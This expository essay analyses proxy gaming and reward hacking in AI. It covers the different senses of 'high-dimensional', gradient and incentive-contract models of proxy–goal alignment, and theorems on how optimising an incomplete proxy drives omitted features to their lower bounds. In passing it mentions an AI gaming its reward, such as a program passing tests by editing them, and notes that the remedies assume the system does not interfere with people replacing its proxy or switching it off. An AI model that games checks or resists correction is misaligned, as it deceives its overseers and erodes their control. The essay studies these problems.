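# What "high-dimensional" means in arguments about proxy gaming

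## Proxies, goals and five meanings of dimension

Proxy gaming, or reward hacking, means raising a score in ways that do not serve its purpose. The score is the proxy, a single number that a machine or institution optimises in place of something harder to measure. The goal is what the designer wants. A school can raise its exam results by drilling pupils in exam technique without improving their knowledge of the subject. A program rewarded for passing tests can pass them by editing the tests. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is popularly summarised as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

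*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats both the goal and the proxy as functions that take the state of a system and return one number, and describes four ways the proxy can fail to track the goal. First, selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that raised the score. Second, very high scores may lie in a region where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds. Third, an intervention to raise the score may break the causal link that made the score informative. Fourth, other people who know that the score matters may work to corrupt it. None of these failures requires many dimensions, and the first occurs even when the proxy is just the goal plus random noise.

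Many arguments about AI nevertheless give dimension the leading part. In outline they run like this:

1. AI systems are high-dimensional.
2. In high dimensions, a single-number proxy matches the goal only in part.
3. Optimisation finds the part where the two do not match.
4. So the system games the proxy.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives a recent version of the argument. It holds that human objectives such as truthfulness and safety are high-dimensional, and that any score compresses them, so that different behaviours receive the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may score alike. Training then pushes the model towards whichever behaviour earns that score more easily. But the survey also calls the spaces in which large models operate "high-dimensional", which is a different claim. It is easy to grant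 that the model or its surroundings are high-dimensional, and plausible that a score compresses what people care about, but the conclusion does not follow unless both premises are about the same thing.

A problem can be high-dimensional in one of these senses and low-dimensional in another. A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and a neural network that learns to solve it may have millions of adjustable parameters. But if the only goal is a solved cube, a single number recording whether the cube is solved captures the whole goal.

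The second premise, taken alone, is also disputed. Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking as "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, replies that compression alone does not prove this, because a single number can rank the possible outputs of a task perfectly. In Wahi's account, reward hacking requires both a score that omits or mismeasures something and an optimiser able to exploit the error. This seems right, since the goal in Manheim and Garrabrant's set-up is itself a single number. It is harmless for a proxy to produce a single number, but the information that goes into it matters.

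### The terms of reinforcement learning

Much of the theory belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The example of a thermostat is enough to introduce its small vocabulary.

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, here whether the room is cold or warm. An action is one of the options open to the system at each step, such as heater on or heater off. The policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. After each step the system receives a numerical reward. The return is the sum of all rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor usually written γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at each of three successive steps gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

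One further quantity is less familiar and does a great deal of work in the theory. The visit counts of a policy, which the technical literature calls its occupancy measure, record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted in the same way. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define the visit count η of state s and action a as

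η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the sum runs over all time steps t and P is the probability that the system is in s and takes a at step t.

Suppose the thermostat starts in a cold room, switches the heater on, and from the next step onwards sits in a warm room with the heater off. The visit count of "heater on, room cold" is 1, and the visit count of "heater off, room warm" is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. The return is the sum of each visit count multiplied by its reward. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each step in a warm room and 0 otherwise, the proxy return is 9. If the owner also cares about fuel, and counts each step of heating in a cold room as a loss of 2, the true return is 9 − 2 = 7. The goal and the proxy are therefore two sets of weights on the same visit counts. Proxy gaming is a change in the visit counts that raises the proxy return but not the true return.

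### What the word can count

The first meaning of dimension is the number of states. Mathematicians would normally use the word for the number of state variables. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give an example from the building game Minecraft. A world of 1,000 by 1,000 by 1,000 cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block, has a billion state variables. Its number of states is 440 multiplied by itself a billion times, which has about 2.6 billion digits. Adding one cell adds one state variable but multiplies the number of states by 440.

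Dimension may instead mean the number of actions available at each step. If the controls are continuous, this number depends on how finely they are divided. A valve that opens in tenths has 11 settings. One that opens in hundredths has 101, and two such valves have 10,201 combinations.

When people call a neural network high-dimensional, they often mean that it has many policy parameters, the adjustable numbers that define the policy. These parameters are part of the system, not the world around it.

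A fourth meaning is the number of goal features, the separate aspects of an outcome that people care about. Coverage is the share of these features that the proxy responds to. The number of features depends more on judgment than the other counts do, because one person could list "security" as a single feature and another could split it into twenty, which would also change the coverage.

The last meaning is openness, or how large and unforeseeable the set of reachable outcomes is. Openness has no natural unit, but one stand-in is attainability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines attainability as the chance that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments the designer thinks possible. The lower the attainability of every outcome, the more open the environment.

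Two invented systems illustrate the five meanings. The first is a household thermostat that reads the temperature from 10 to 30 degrees in half-degree steps and records whether the heater is on. The 41 possible readings and two heater settings give 82 states. Its policy consists of two temperatures, one for switching the heater on and one for switching it off. The owner cares about warmth and the fuel bill, while the proxy is time spent near 20 degrees. The designer estimates that the heater is strong enough to reach 20 degrees by seven in the morning in 95 out of 100 houses.

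The second is a coding agent, a language model that maintains software and is rewarded for passing unit tests, which are small automatic checks on pieces of code. It works on 10,000 characters of code, each of which can be any of 100 symbols, and writes one word fragment at a time from a vocabulary of 50,000. Its owner cares about twelve things, including correctness, security and readability, and the test results depend on three of them. An outcome is the whole record of future requests and logs, and the agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being able to bring about any particular record.

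| Meaning | Unit | Thermostat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | states | 82 | 1 followed by 20,000 zeros |
| Number of actions | actions per step | 2 | 50,000 |
| Policy parameters | adjustable numbers | 2 | 10 billion |
| Goal features | features, with coverage | 2, coverage 1/2 | 12, coverage 1/4 |
| Openness | attainability of one outcome | 0.95 | at most 0.000001 |

The coding agent is larger on every row, but the rows measure different quantities, and each can change without the others. If a network of a million parameters replaced the thermostat's two switching temperatures, the thermostat would still have 82 states and two actions. A sensor that reads to a hundredth of a degree would raise the number of states to 4,002, but the owner would still care about warmth and fuel. Putting the original device in a ward for premature babies would lengthen the list of goal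 features without changing the hardware. If the coding agent could only accept or reject other people's changes, it would have two actions per step, like the thermostat, but still have 10 billion parameters.

Some of the counts also depend on how we describe the system. If we treat a command of 20 word fragments as one step of the coding agent, instead of a single fragment, the number of possible actions per step rises from 50,000 to roughly 1 followed by 94 zeros, even though the agent hasn't changed.

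The best-known short statement of the worry comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got what he asked for, not what he wanted.

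Dimension here means the number of goal features. Strictly, n counts everything the system can adjust, including things people are indifferent to, but the harm arises only when a neglected variable is also a goal feature. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) builds a formal model on the same idea, in which all n variables matter to people. In that case, k divided by n is the coverage. The number of states and the number of parameters don't matter, and n can be small. The thermostat fits the description with n = 2 and k = 1, because a reward for warmth alone gives it no reason to save fuel, even with a window open.

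### How to measure the divergence

The phrase "the proxy diverges from the goal" is as loose as "high-dimensional". Three measures of divergence are common, all in units of the goal. The shortfall from the best is the best achievable value of the goal minus the value the optimised system delivers. The fall below the start is the value before optimisation minus the delivered value. The drop from a peak is the highest value reached during optimisation minus the delivered value.

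Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which all three can be calculated. People care about two features, x and y, say happiness and beauty, and the goal is their sum. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20. Within these limits, the goal is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. The proxy is x alone, which is highest when y is zero and x is about 4.25, so the total is also about 4.25.

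Suppose the world starts at x = 2 and y = 2, a total of 4, and the optimiser first uses up the spare resources. It raises x to 4 while y stays at 2, so the total climbs to 6. After that, x can rise only at the expense of y, and the total falls to 4.25. The shortfall from the best is about 2.4, and the drop from the peak is 1.75. The fall below the start is −0.25, meaning that people end up slightly better off than if they had never optimised. The same run of the same proxy therefore counts as a large failure, a clear case of overshooting or a small success, depending on the measure.

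Each measure has a weakness. The fall below the start depends on where the start is. From x = 3 and y = 3, which Neth also considers, the same final state is a loss of 1.75. The drop from a peak depends on the route. If the optimiser had moved in a straight line from (2, 2) to the final state, giving up y from the outset, the total would have risen steadily from 4 to 4.25 and the drop would be zero. Karwowski and colleagues use a drop from a peak, which they call the normalised drop height. They scale the true return so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then track it as optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the system pursues the proxy, increases.

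The shortfall from the best outcome doesn't depend on the starting point or the route taken, and it is the usual measure in reinforcement learning theory. Marklund and colleagues point out in their paper on catastrophic performance that it doesn't distinguish harmful outcomes from merely imperfect ones. They prefer to ask first whether the outcome is worse than it would have been with no agent, and then how much worse. The second question matters because a robot that knocks over a vase has made things worse without causing a catastrophe.

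Wahi warns that subtracting one score from the other gives a result that depends on the proxy's units and zero point. Neth's example shows that the difference can mislead badly even when the units match. The goal starts at 4 and the proxy at 2, and both end at 4.25. The gap shrinks from 2 to zero while beauty also falls to zero.

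## How parameters, actions, states and outcomes are linked

Four of the five counts measure links in a single causal chain, which may be why writers so easily switch from one to another. Parameters change actions, actions change states, and states change goal features. For example, if the owner of a thermostat raises the temperature at which the heater comes on, the heater runs for longer. That changes the room's temperature and the amount of fuel in the tank, and so the owner's comfort and heating bill. The fifth count, openness, is outside this chain because it concerns which outcomes the system could reach at all.

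For a small enough change, each link is roughly linear, so doubling the change roughly doubles the effect. Each link can then be described by a matrix, or table of numbers. M₁ shows how much a change in each parameter changes each action, M₂ how much a change in each action changes each state variable, and M₃ how much a change in each state variable changes each goal feature. Multiplying them gives one matrix for the whole chain, M = M₃M₂M₁, with a row for every goal feature and a column for every parameter.

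The list c holds the proxy's weights on the features, with a zero for each feature that does not affect the proxy, and the list w holds the goal's weights on the same features. If the proxy or the goal is a curved function, its weights are its slopes at the current point.

Training usually proceeds by gradient steps. A gradient step changes every parameter in proportion to that parameter's effect on the score. Those effects are Mᵀc, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped, so that it carries weights on features back to the parameters. A step of size ε therefore changes the parameters by ε·Mᵀc and the features by ε·MMᵀc. Weighting the features by w gives the result for the goal:

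change in goal = ε · (c·MMᵀw)

The dot means that we multiply each parameter's effect on the proxy by its effect on the goal, then add up the products. A parameter contributes positively if it raises both, and negatively if it raises the proxy but lowers the goal. A parameter with no effect on the proxy contributes nothing, even if it could improve the goal a lot, because the step doesn't change it. The proxy itself never falls, because replacing w with c turns every product into a square.

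The matrix in the middle, MMᵀ, has one row and one column per feature. Each entry measures how far one feature moves when training pushes on another, so together the entries describe the coupling between features.

### How many directions an outcome can move in

The rank of M is the number of independent directions in which small changes to the parameters can move the goal features. It cannot exceed the smallest count in the chain, because the rank of a product of matrices is at most the smallest rank among them, and no matrix has a higher rank than its number of rows or columns. Suppose a network with a million parameters controls one valve, which keeps the same setting all day. Any small change to the parameters can affect the room only by opening the valve slightly more or slightly less. Warmth and fuel use therefore move along a single line, and another million parameters would not add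 a second one.

If a policy reacts to its surroundings, we have to count a separate setting for each situation it can distinguish. A policy that sets one valve according to 41 possible temperature readings therefore has 41 settings. If the policy chooses at random among fixed options, the settings are the probabilities of those options. The total also grows with each time step. A robot with six motors that acts a thousand times issues 6,000 motor commands, so having only six motors no longer seems to be a bottleneck.

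*Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the states a neural policy can reach locally during training lie on a surface whose dimension grows at most in proportion to the number of action variables, however many numbers describe the state. This is because the policy is a fixed function of the state, so it can't issue an arbitrary command at each moment, and because gradient training restricts which functions it can become. The proof covers only environments without randomness and an idealised, extremely wide two-layer network, but the paper also estimates the dimension in four simulated robot environments and finds it consistent with the bound.

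For the coding agent described earlier, the narrowest link is the list of 12 goal features. A small change to the agent's 10 billion parameters can move those features in at most 12 independent directions. MMᵀ is a symmetric 12-by-12 matrix, so it has at most 78 different numbers, and the parameters affect the outcome of a small gradient step only through these numbers.

### A factory on a river

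An invented factory shows what the numbers in M can do while every count stays the same. The factory has two controls, production a₁ and filtering a₂. People care about its output x and the quality of the river water y. Each unit of production lowers the water quality by β, so

x = a₁ and y = a₂ − βa₁.

The proxy is output alone, with weights c = (1, 0), and the goal is output plus water quality, with weights w = (1, 1). The controls are also the parameters, which keeps the example short.

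A gradient step on the proxy raises production and leaves filtering alone. Output rises by ε and water quality changes by −βε, where β is the strength of the coupling, so the goal changes by (1 − β)ε. Each extra unit of output raises the goal by half a unit if β is 0.5, leaves it unchanged if β is 1, and lowers it by one unit if β is 2. In all three cases the factory has two controls and two goal features, and the proxy's coverage is 1/2, so whether the proxy is useful or harmful depends only on β.

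Suppose the factory installs k identical production lines, each with its own control. A gradient step raises all the controls, so the goal changes by k(1 − β)ε. With a hundred lines, optimizing the proxy improves or damages the goal a hundred times faster than with one. Each unit of output still changes the goal by 1 − β, so adding lines can't turn a good proxy into a bad one or the reverse.

Extra parameters don't affect the sign of the change in the goal here because the factory has only one way to raise output. They can affect it when there is more than one. Suppose the factory has a clean machine, which adds a unit of output without polluting, and a dirty machine, which adds a unit of output but lowers water quality by 3. The clean machine contributes 1 to the change in the goal and the dirty one contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so the step lowers the goal by ε. With three clean machines and one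 dirty one, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1, and training on the same proxy now raises the goal. The rank of M is 2 in both cases. Extra parameters past the limit add no new direction of outcome, but they can change how far training moves along the existing ones.

If the filter in the original factory jams, production is the only working control, M has rank 1, and every possible outcome lies on a line. Along a line, a proxy can only rank outcomes in the same order as the goal, rank them in the reverse order, or have no relation to the goal. If β is 0.5, more output always means a higher total, so output ranks the factory's settings exactly as the goal does, even though it omits half of what people care about. If β is 2, it ranks them in reverse. If β is 1, the goal has the same value at every setting.

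The proxy and the goal can partially agree only if there is a second direction. With the filter working again and β at 0.5, a step of length 1 along the proxy's gradient raises the goal by 0.5. The best step of the same length, which mostly increases filtering, would raise it by about 1.12, so following the proxy achieves less than half of the available improvement. Most arguments about proxy gaming concern this case, and two directions are enough to produce it.

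### The angle between measure and objective

Economists studying pay came to much the same view. George Baker analysed distorted performance measures in a 1992 paper and again in 2002. The later paper, *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two quantities: distortion, which concerns the actions the measure encourages, and risk, which concerns luck.

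Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a simple version with two actions. The worker's contribution to the firm is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ plus noise, while the measured performance is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ plus noise. The worker receives a bonus of b for each unit of measured performance, and each action costs the worker half its square in effort. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate is

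b = (|f| / |g|) · cos θ,

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the two lists of effects, drawn as arrows, and θ is the angle between them. Gibbons calls the two factors scaling and alignment. If small efforts raise the measure a great deal but the contribution only a little, the bonus should be small. If the arrows are at right angles, paying for the measure is almost useless.

The arrows f and g are Mᵀw and Mᵀc, the effects of the controls on the goal and on the proxy. For the factory, f = (1 − β, 1) and g = (1, 0), and the best bonus per unit of output is 1 − β.

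Baker measured alignment by the cosine. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, squares it, because the square equals the surplus the firm and the worker can achieve with the performance measure, as a share of the greatest possible surplus. The surplus is the worker's contribution minus the cost of effort. The calculation again assumes a worker who doesn't mind risk.

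| β | Best bonus per unit of output | Angle | Share of best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45° | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 63° | 1/5 |
| 1 | 0 | 90° | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 135° | 1/2 |

The measure in the last row is as valuable as the one in the first, but only because the firm can reverse the bonus and charge the manager for each unit of output. A system that maximises output does not make this correction. The sign of the cosine therefore matters for proxy gaming, but squaring the cosine removes it.

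The gradients of a proxy and a goal at the same point always lie in one plane, so a single angle describes how their directions differ, whether there are two parameters or 10 billion. Dimension could still affect how large that angle tends to be. If a designer chose the proxy's direction uniformly at random in a space with r effective directions, the squared cosine of the angle would average 1/r. But designers choose proxies they expect to help, so this average is a poor guide to real cases.

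A high correlation in past data does not guarantee a small angle either. In Gibbons's example, a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price may correlate strongly because the business cycle moves both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager paid on earnings has no reason to take the long-run actions that also support the share price.

The angle also has to be measured after M has carried the weights back to the controls. In the factory, the angle between the original weights c and w is 45 degrees whatever the value of β, but the angle between the carried-back weights ranges from 45 to 135 degrees. Budde makes a similar correction for tasks that interact. In his example, the firm benefits only from the first of two tasks, but the measure counts both equally, so the usual index of alignment is 1/2. If doing more of one task makes the other easier, the best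 plan includes some of both anyway, and the corrected index is 3/4. Budde's formula puts a matrix describing the costs of effort between the two sets of weights, in the same position as MMᵀ in the linear chain.

Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics*, shows how much this can matter when workers dislike risk and luck affects the measure. Schnedler proves that a perfectly aligned measure is guaranteed to beat a misaligned one that responds equally well to effort only if all tasks are equally difficult and none makes another easier or harder. Otherwise the best measure may be almost at right angles to the goal. The factory's production lines have a related effect. With β at 0.5, increasing the number of lines from one to a hundred narrows the angle from 63 to 11 degrees, because it makes output easier to change relative to filtering.

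This counts against the attempt in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) to predict reward hacking from weights alone. The paper applies Baker's work and the multitask model of Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom to AI. It points out that AI designers have an advantage over employers, because a reward model, the network that scores an AI system's outputs, is often differentiable, so software can compute its local weights exactly. The paper uses these weights to derive a distortion index, which for each aspect of quality is the weight that drives the system's behaviour divided by the weight the designer gives that aspect. But in the paper's model each aspect depends only on the effort spent on it, so effort on one aspect can take resources from another but doesn't otherwise affect it. The factory's index would therefore be the same at β = 0 and β = 2,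 although pursuing the proxy raises the goal in one case and lowers it in the other. Knowing c and w is useful, but forecasting the outcome also requires M, and part of M lies in the outside world, where nobody can simply compute it.

Scaling and alignment also appear in success conditioning, a training method in which a policy learns to imitate its own successful attempts. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) compares imitating attempts that succeed by a proxy with imitating attempts that succeed by the true reward. In each state, the ratio of the two improvements exactly equals the product of two factors: how much more sharply the proxy separates the actions than the true reward does, and how well the proxy's ranking of the actions correlates with the true ranking. Unlike the gradient formula, this holds for a whole update, not just a very small step.

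The paper's example has 100 options. Ninety-nine are volatile, with payoffs that average 0.5 but are mostly near 0 or near 1. The other reliably gives about 0.9. Under the proxy, a payoff is a success if it exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the good option succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so the proxy identifies the good option well. At 0.99, the good option succeeds about 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one about 6%, so imitating successes lowers the average payoff. The effect of imitation has changed sign again, although the 100 options are the same and the score is still a single number.

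### Beyond the first small step

The linear chain describes what happens near one point. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, increasing happiness doesn't reduce beauty while spare resources last, so β is zero at the start. Once the resources run out, each small increase in happiness x reduces beauty y by 2ˣ⁻ʸ times as much, so β is 4 when the optimiser first reaches the limit, at x = 4 and y = 2, and 19 when beauty reaches zero. The local formula is correct at every point along the way, but a calculation at the start would not have shown where the process would end.

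A proxy that contains an error can also lead to a better result than an accurate reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers a policy that must learn to prefer the best of several outputs when a second output is mediocre. If the internal descriptions of the two outputs are similar enough, training that makes the mediocre one less likely can hold back the best one as well. The paper proves that a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output a low reward can then stop the policy from ever settling on the best output. If the second output is actually poor, a proxy that overrates it as mediocre can help for the same reason.

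The model also covers only the actions that somebody has put into it. Gibbons recalls that Sears once paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised. A matrix that included only honest repairs would have shown profit and service rising together. But mechanics also misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. Selling needless repairs has to be added to M as a new column, with a positive effect on the proxy and a negative one on the goal. Calculations with the old columns would not have revealed this action.

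## What happens to the goal features a proxy leaves out

The slopes at a starting point can't show where a long optimisation will end. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study the end point directly. Their model contains only goal features, a limit on resources and a proxy that keeps rising, with no parameters, actions or learning. Their main theorems formalise Russell's remark about extreme values.

A state of the world is a list of n numbers, one for each goal feature. The model rests on four assumptions:

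1. The goal rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same.
2. The proxy responds to only k of the n features, where k is less than n, and it rises in each of those k.
3. Every state has a cost, which also rises in each feature. Only states within a fixed budget are feasible.
4. Each feature has a lower bound.

The goal, the proxy and the cost are all continuous. The system starts in a feasible state and moves through other feasible states, by any route, until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

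The third assumption means that every feature uses up something, such as money, land or attention, that could have gone to another feature.

### Why omitted features fall to their lower bounds

The first theorem is that if the system settles in a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. If an omitted feature were still above its lower bound, reducing it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy, which doesn't respond to that feature. Those resources could then be used to increase a feature that does raise the proxy. The result would be a feasible state with a higher proxy value, so the system had not reached the maximum.

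Neth's example of happiness and beauty illustrates the argument. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither feature can be negative, and the proxy is happiness, x, alone. At x = 4 and y = 2, the two terms are 16 and 4, which use up the budget. Cutting beauty to 1 frees 2 and raises happiness to 4.17. Cutting beauty to 0 frees another 1 and raises happiness to 4.25. The second cut raises happiness less than half as much as the first, but a system that maximises the proxy still makes it.

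The proof works for any k smaller than n. It doesn't require the goal to depend on the features in the proxy, so it also covers proxies that are merely correlated with the goal. But it doesn't show that the final state is bad. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note, that state "may not even be suboptimal".

### A recommender system with four features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a platform that recommends content. Its designers' goal is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell optimised this proxy, the goal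 rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting value. The same happened when they used any other pair of features as the proxy.

Suppose the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, and the platform starts with 2 units of each and 6 units each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. Each feature uses resources equal to its square, so the platform starts out using 80 of the 100 available. Using the other 20 raises revenue and engagement to 3.74 each and the total to about 19.5. After that, the system can raise the proxy only by taking resources from diversity and well-being. The total still rises at first, because a cut in a large feature frees enough resources for a bigger increase in a small one. It peaks at 20, when all four features stand at 5. But the proxy can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and the other two are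 at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

### How far the goal can fall

The damage in that example is limited because, with squared costs, pushing well-being below zero uses as many resources as raising it above zero, so the system gains nothing by going lower. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers cases without such a limit. For any level of the goal, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy by any route will eventually bring the goal down to that level or below it, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough and a condition called compactness holds.

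The compactness condition applies to the set of states that are within the budget and at least as good as some chosen level, ignoring the lower bounds on features. For every choice of level, this set must include its own boundary and not extend forever in any direction. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must either exceed the budget or make the world bad.

The proof extends the earlier one. A state is acceptable if it is feasible and at least as good as the chosen level. Compactness ensures that one of the acceptable states has the highest proxy value among them. From that state, the system can lower an omitted feature and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, as long as the feature's lower bound allows it. The resulting state is feasible and has a higher proxy value than any acceptable state, so a system that maximizes the proxy must end up in an unacceptable one.

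In Neth's example, the loss grows without limit as we lower the floor under beauty. With a floor of −10 instead of 0, happiness ends at about 4.32 and the total is −5.68. With a floor of −100, happiness is higher by less than 0.0001, and the total is −95.68. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes arbitrarily large losses in omitted features, in exchange for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy, as the general result of optimising a proxy that leaves out relevant features. But such losses are possible only where the omitted features have room to fall. Hadfield-Menell made this qualification in a podcast interview, Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021), summarising the result as utility either reaching a minimum at certain features or falling without limit "if you don't hit any environmental bounds".

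Compactness can also fail. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, the goal is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the system gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so pursuing the proxy improves the goal however far x falls. If the proxy were x, each added unit of x would require giving up a unit of y, and the goal would fall without limit. So without compactness, an incomplete proxy is not guaranteed to be disastrous, but it may be.

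Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give three conditions that are easier to check and together ensure compactness. They define the sensitivity of a feature as the gain in the goal per unit of resources used on it. Sensitivity must fall towards zero as the feature grows, a form of diminishing returns. The goal and the resources used must each be a sum of separate terms, one per feature. Raising a feature by one unit must always use at least some fixed amount of resources. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, combines these conditions with sufficiently low lower bounds to describe when using the system is worse than not using it.

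### Neth's objections

Neth accepts the theorems but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail. It is too weak in one way, because it implies only that the goal would fall if some lower bound were low enough, and real lower bounds may not be that low.

The original version of the two-feature example satisfies compactness, but its final state is better than a start at (2, 2) and worse than a start at (3, 3). Whether people gain or lose depends on the starting point and the lower bound, and the compactness condition doesn't involve either.

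Compactness is also too strong in another way, because it rules out any goal that has a limit to how bad things can get. If we choose a level below that limit, every feasible state is at least that good, so the set we have to check contains all of them. Lowering a feature always makes a state use fewer resources, so the set extends downwards forever and can't be compact. Yet a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad the outcome can be.

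Neth replaces the total t = x + y with 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new goal ranks states in the same order as the old one. The best state is still about (3.32, 3.32), and maximising happiness still eliminates beauty. But compactness no longer holds, so the second theorem doesn't apply.

The size of the loss changes too. Going from (3, 3) to the proxy's optimum lowers the old goal from 6 to 4.25 and the new one from 0.998 to 0.986. If we removed the floor under beauty, the old goal would fall without limit, while the new one would only approach zero. Whether the loss is unlimited therefore depends on the scale we use to measure the goal, as well as on what happens to the world. Neth adds that we have reason to avoid unbounded utilities anyway, because they cause problems in decisions under uncertainty.

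### Two conditions about balance

Neth's replacements for compactness don't depend on the scale in this way. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state that maximises the goal has at least one omitted feature above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy sends all the omitted features to their lower bounds, so the final state falls short of the best.

In the two-feature example, beauty is well above zero in the best state, so Minimal Balance holds, and the shortfall is about 2.4. Neth also uses the shortfall to work out the value of better measurement. Finding out the true goal and maximising it is worth doing if it means giving up less than 2.4 units.

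Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing the features to parties who bargain over fixed resources. A settlement that gives nothing to any of the absent parties is unlikely to be the best one, but it can be. Suppose the budget is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, the goal is x + 2y and neither feature can be negative. The first feature now uses eight times as much of the budget as before and counts half as much toward the goal as the second. The best feasible state has none of the first feature, so maximizing a proxy that leaves it out produces that state. Compactness holds in this case, so it doesn't guarantee even a shortfall.

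The second condition, Actual Balance, requires some omitted feature to start above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound to be worse than the starting state. Since maximising the proxy sends the feature to its lower bound, people end up worse off than if they had done nothing. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department could perhaps accept slightly less significant papers in return for more of them, but if its papers had no significance at all, no number of them would make up for it.

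In the two-feature example, the best state without beauty has a total of 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2).

| Condition | What it implies about maximising the proxy | Changes of scale that preserve it | Start at (2, 2) | Start at (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Unlimited loss, if an omitted feature can fall far enough | Multiplying the goal by a positive number or adding a constant | Holds | Holds |
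| Minimal Balance | The final state is not the best | Any that keep the same best states | Holds | Holds |
| Actual Balance | The final state is worse than the start | Any that keep the same ranking | Fails | Holds |

Actual Balance is a much more modest assumption than compactness, because people can use it without putting numbers on how good each state is. It is also very close to the conclusion. The first theorem establishes that an omitted feature will fall to its lower bound, and Actual Balance adds that this would be worse than the status quo, whatever the proxy gained. The theorem doesn't settle whether that is true in a particular case, so people have to judge it themselves. It's easy to accept for a hospital that measures waiting times and leaves out patient safety, but much harder for a bakery that measures sales and leaves out the colour of its boxes.

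### Remedies and what they assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose several remedies that don't require a complete proxy. For these results, they keep the compactness assumption and also assume that the goal and the cost function are smooth, and that each extra unit of a feature adds no more to the goal, and no less to the cost function, than the unit before it.

One remedy is to make the system hold the omitted features constant. If the proxy also weights its own features correctly, every gain in the proxy is a gain in the goal. Starting from (3, 3) with beauty fixed at 3, happiness can rise only to about 3.58, which gives a total of 6.58, close to the best possible.

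Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the features a proxy omits are presumably numerous and unknown, which makes them difficult to hold constant. Holding them constant may also be undesirable. A reviewer of their paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, gave the example of a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy. The system would have to keep cutting the tree to keep its height constant. A rule that omitted features may rise but not fall would let the tree grow, but somebody would still have to measure its height.

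Another remedy is to let people replace the proxy, or switch the system off, at regular intervals. This doesn't help without further assumptions, because between two checks a system could destroy a huge amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted feature only to free resources for the proxy.

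People can then choose the k features with the highest sensitivity as the proxy. Near the current state, any gain in this proxy is also a gain in the goal. At (4, 2), for example, a small amount of resources adds four times as much to the total if it goes to beauty instead of happiness. People should therefore switch the proxy from happiness to beauty, and the system will move back towards the best state. They have to intervene again when the two features are equal, or the system will overshoot.

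The system must change the world slowly compared with the interval between checks, and it must not interfere with people's ability to change the proxy. The Alignment Newsletter points out that the frequency of the checks matters even if the system can reverse its changes. With more features, improvement is no longer guaranteed once the k + 1 most sensitive features are equally sensitive, which may happen before the system reaches the best state.

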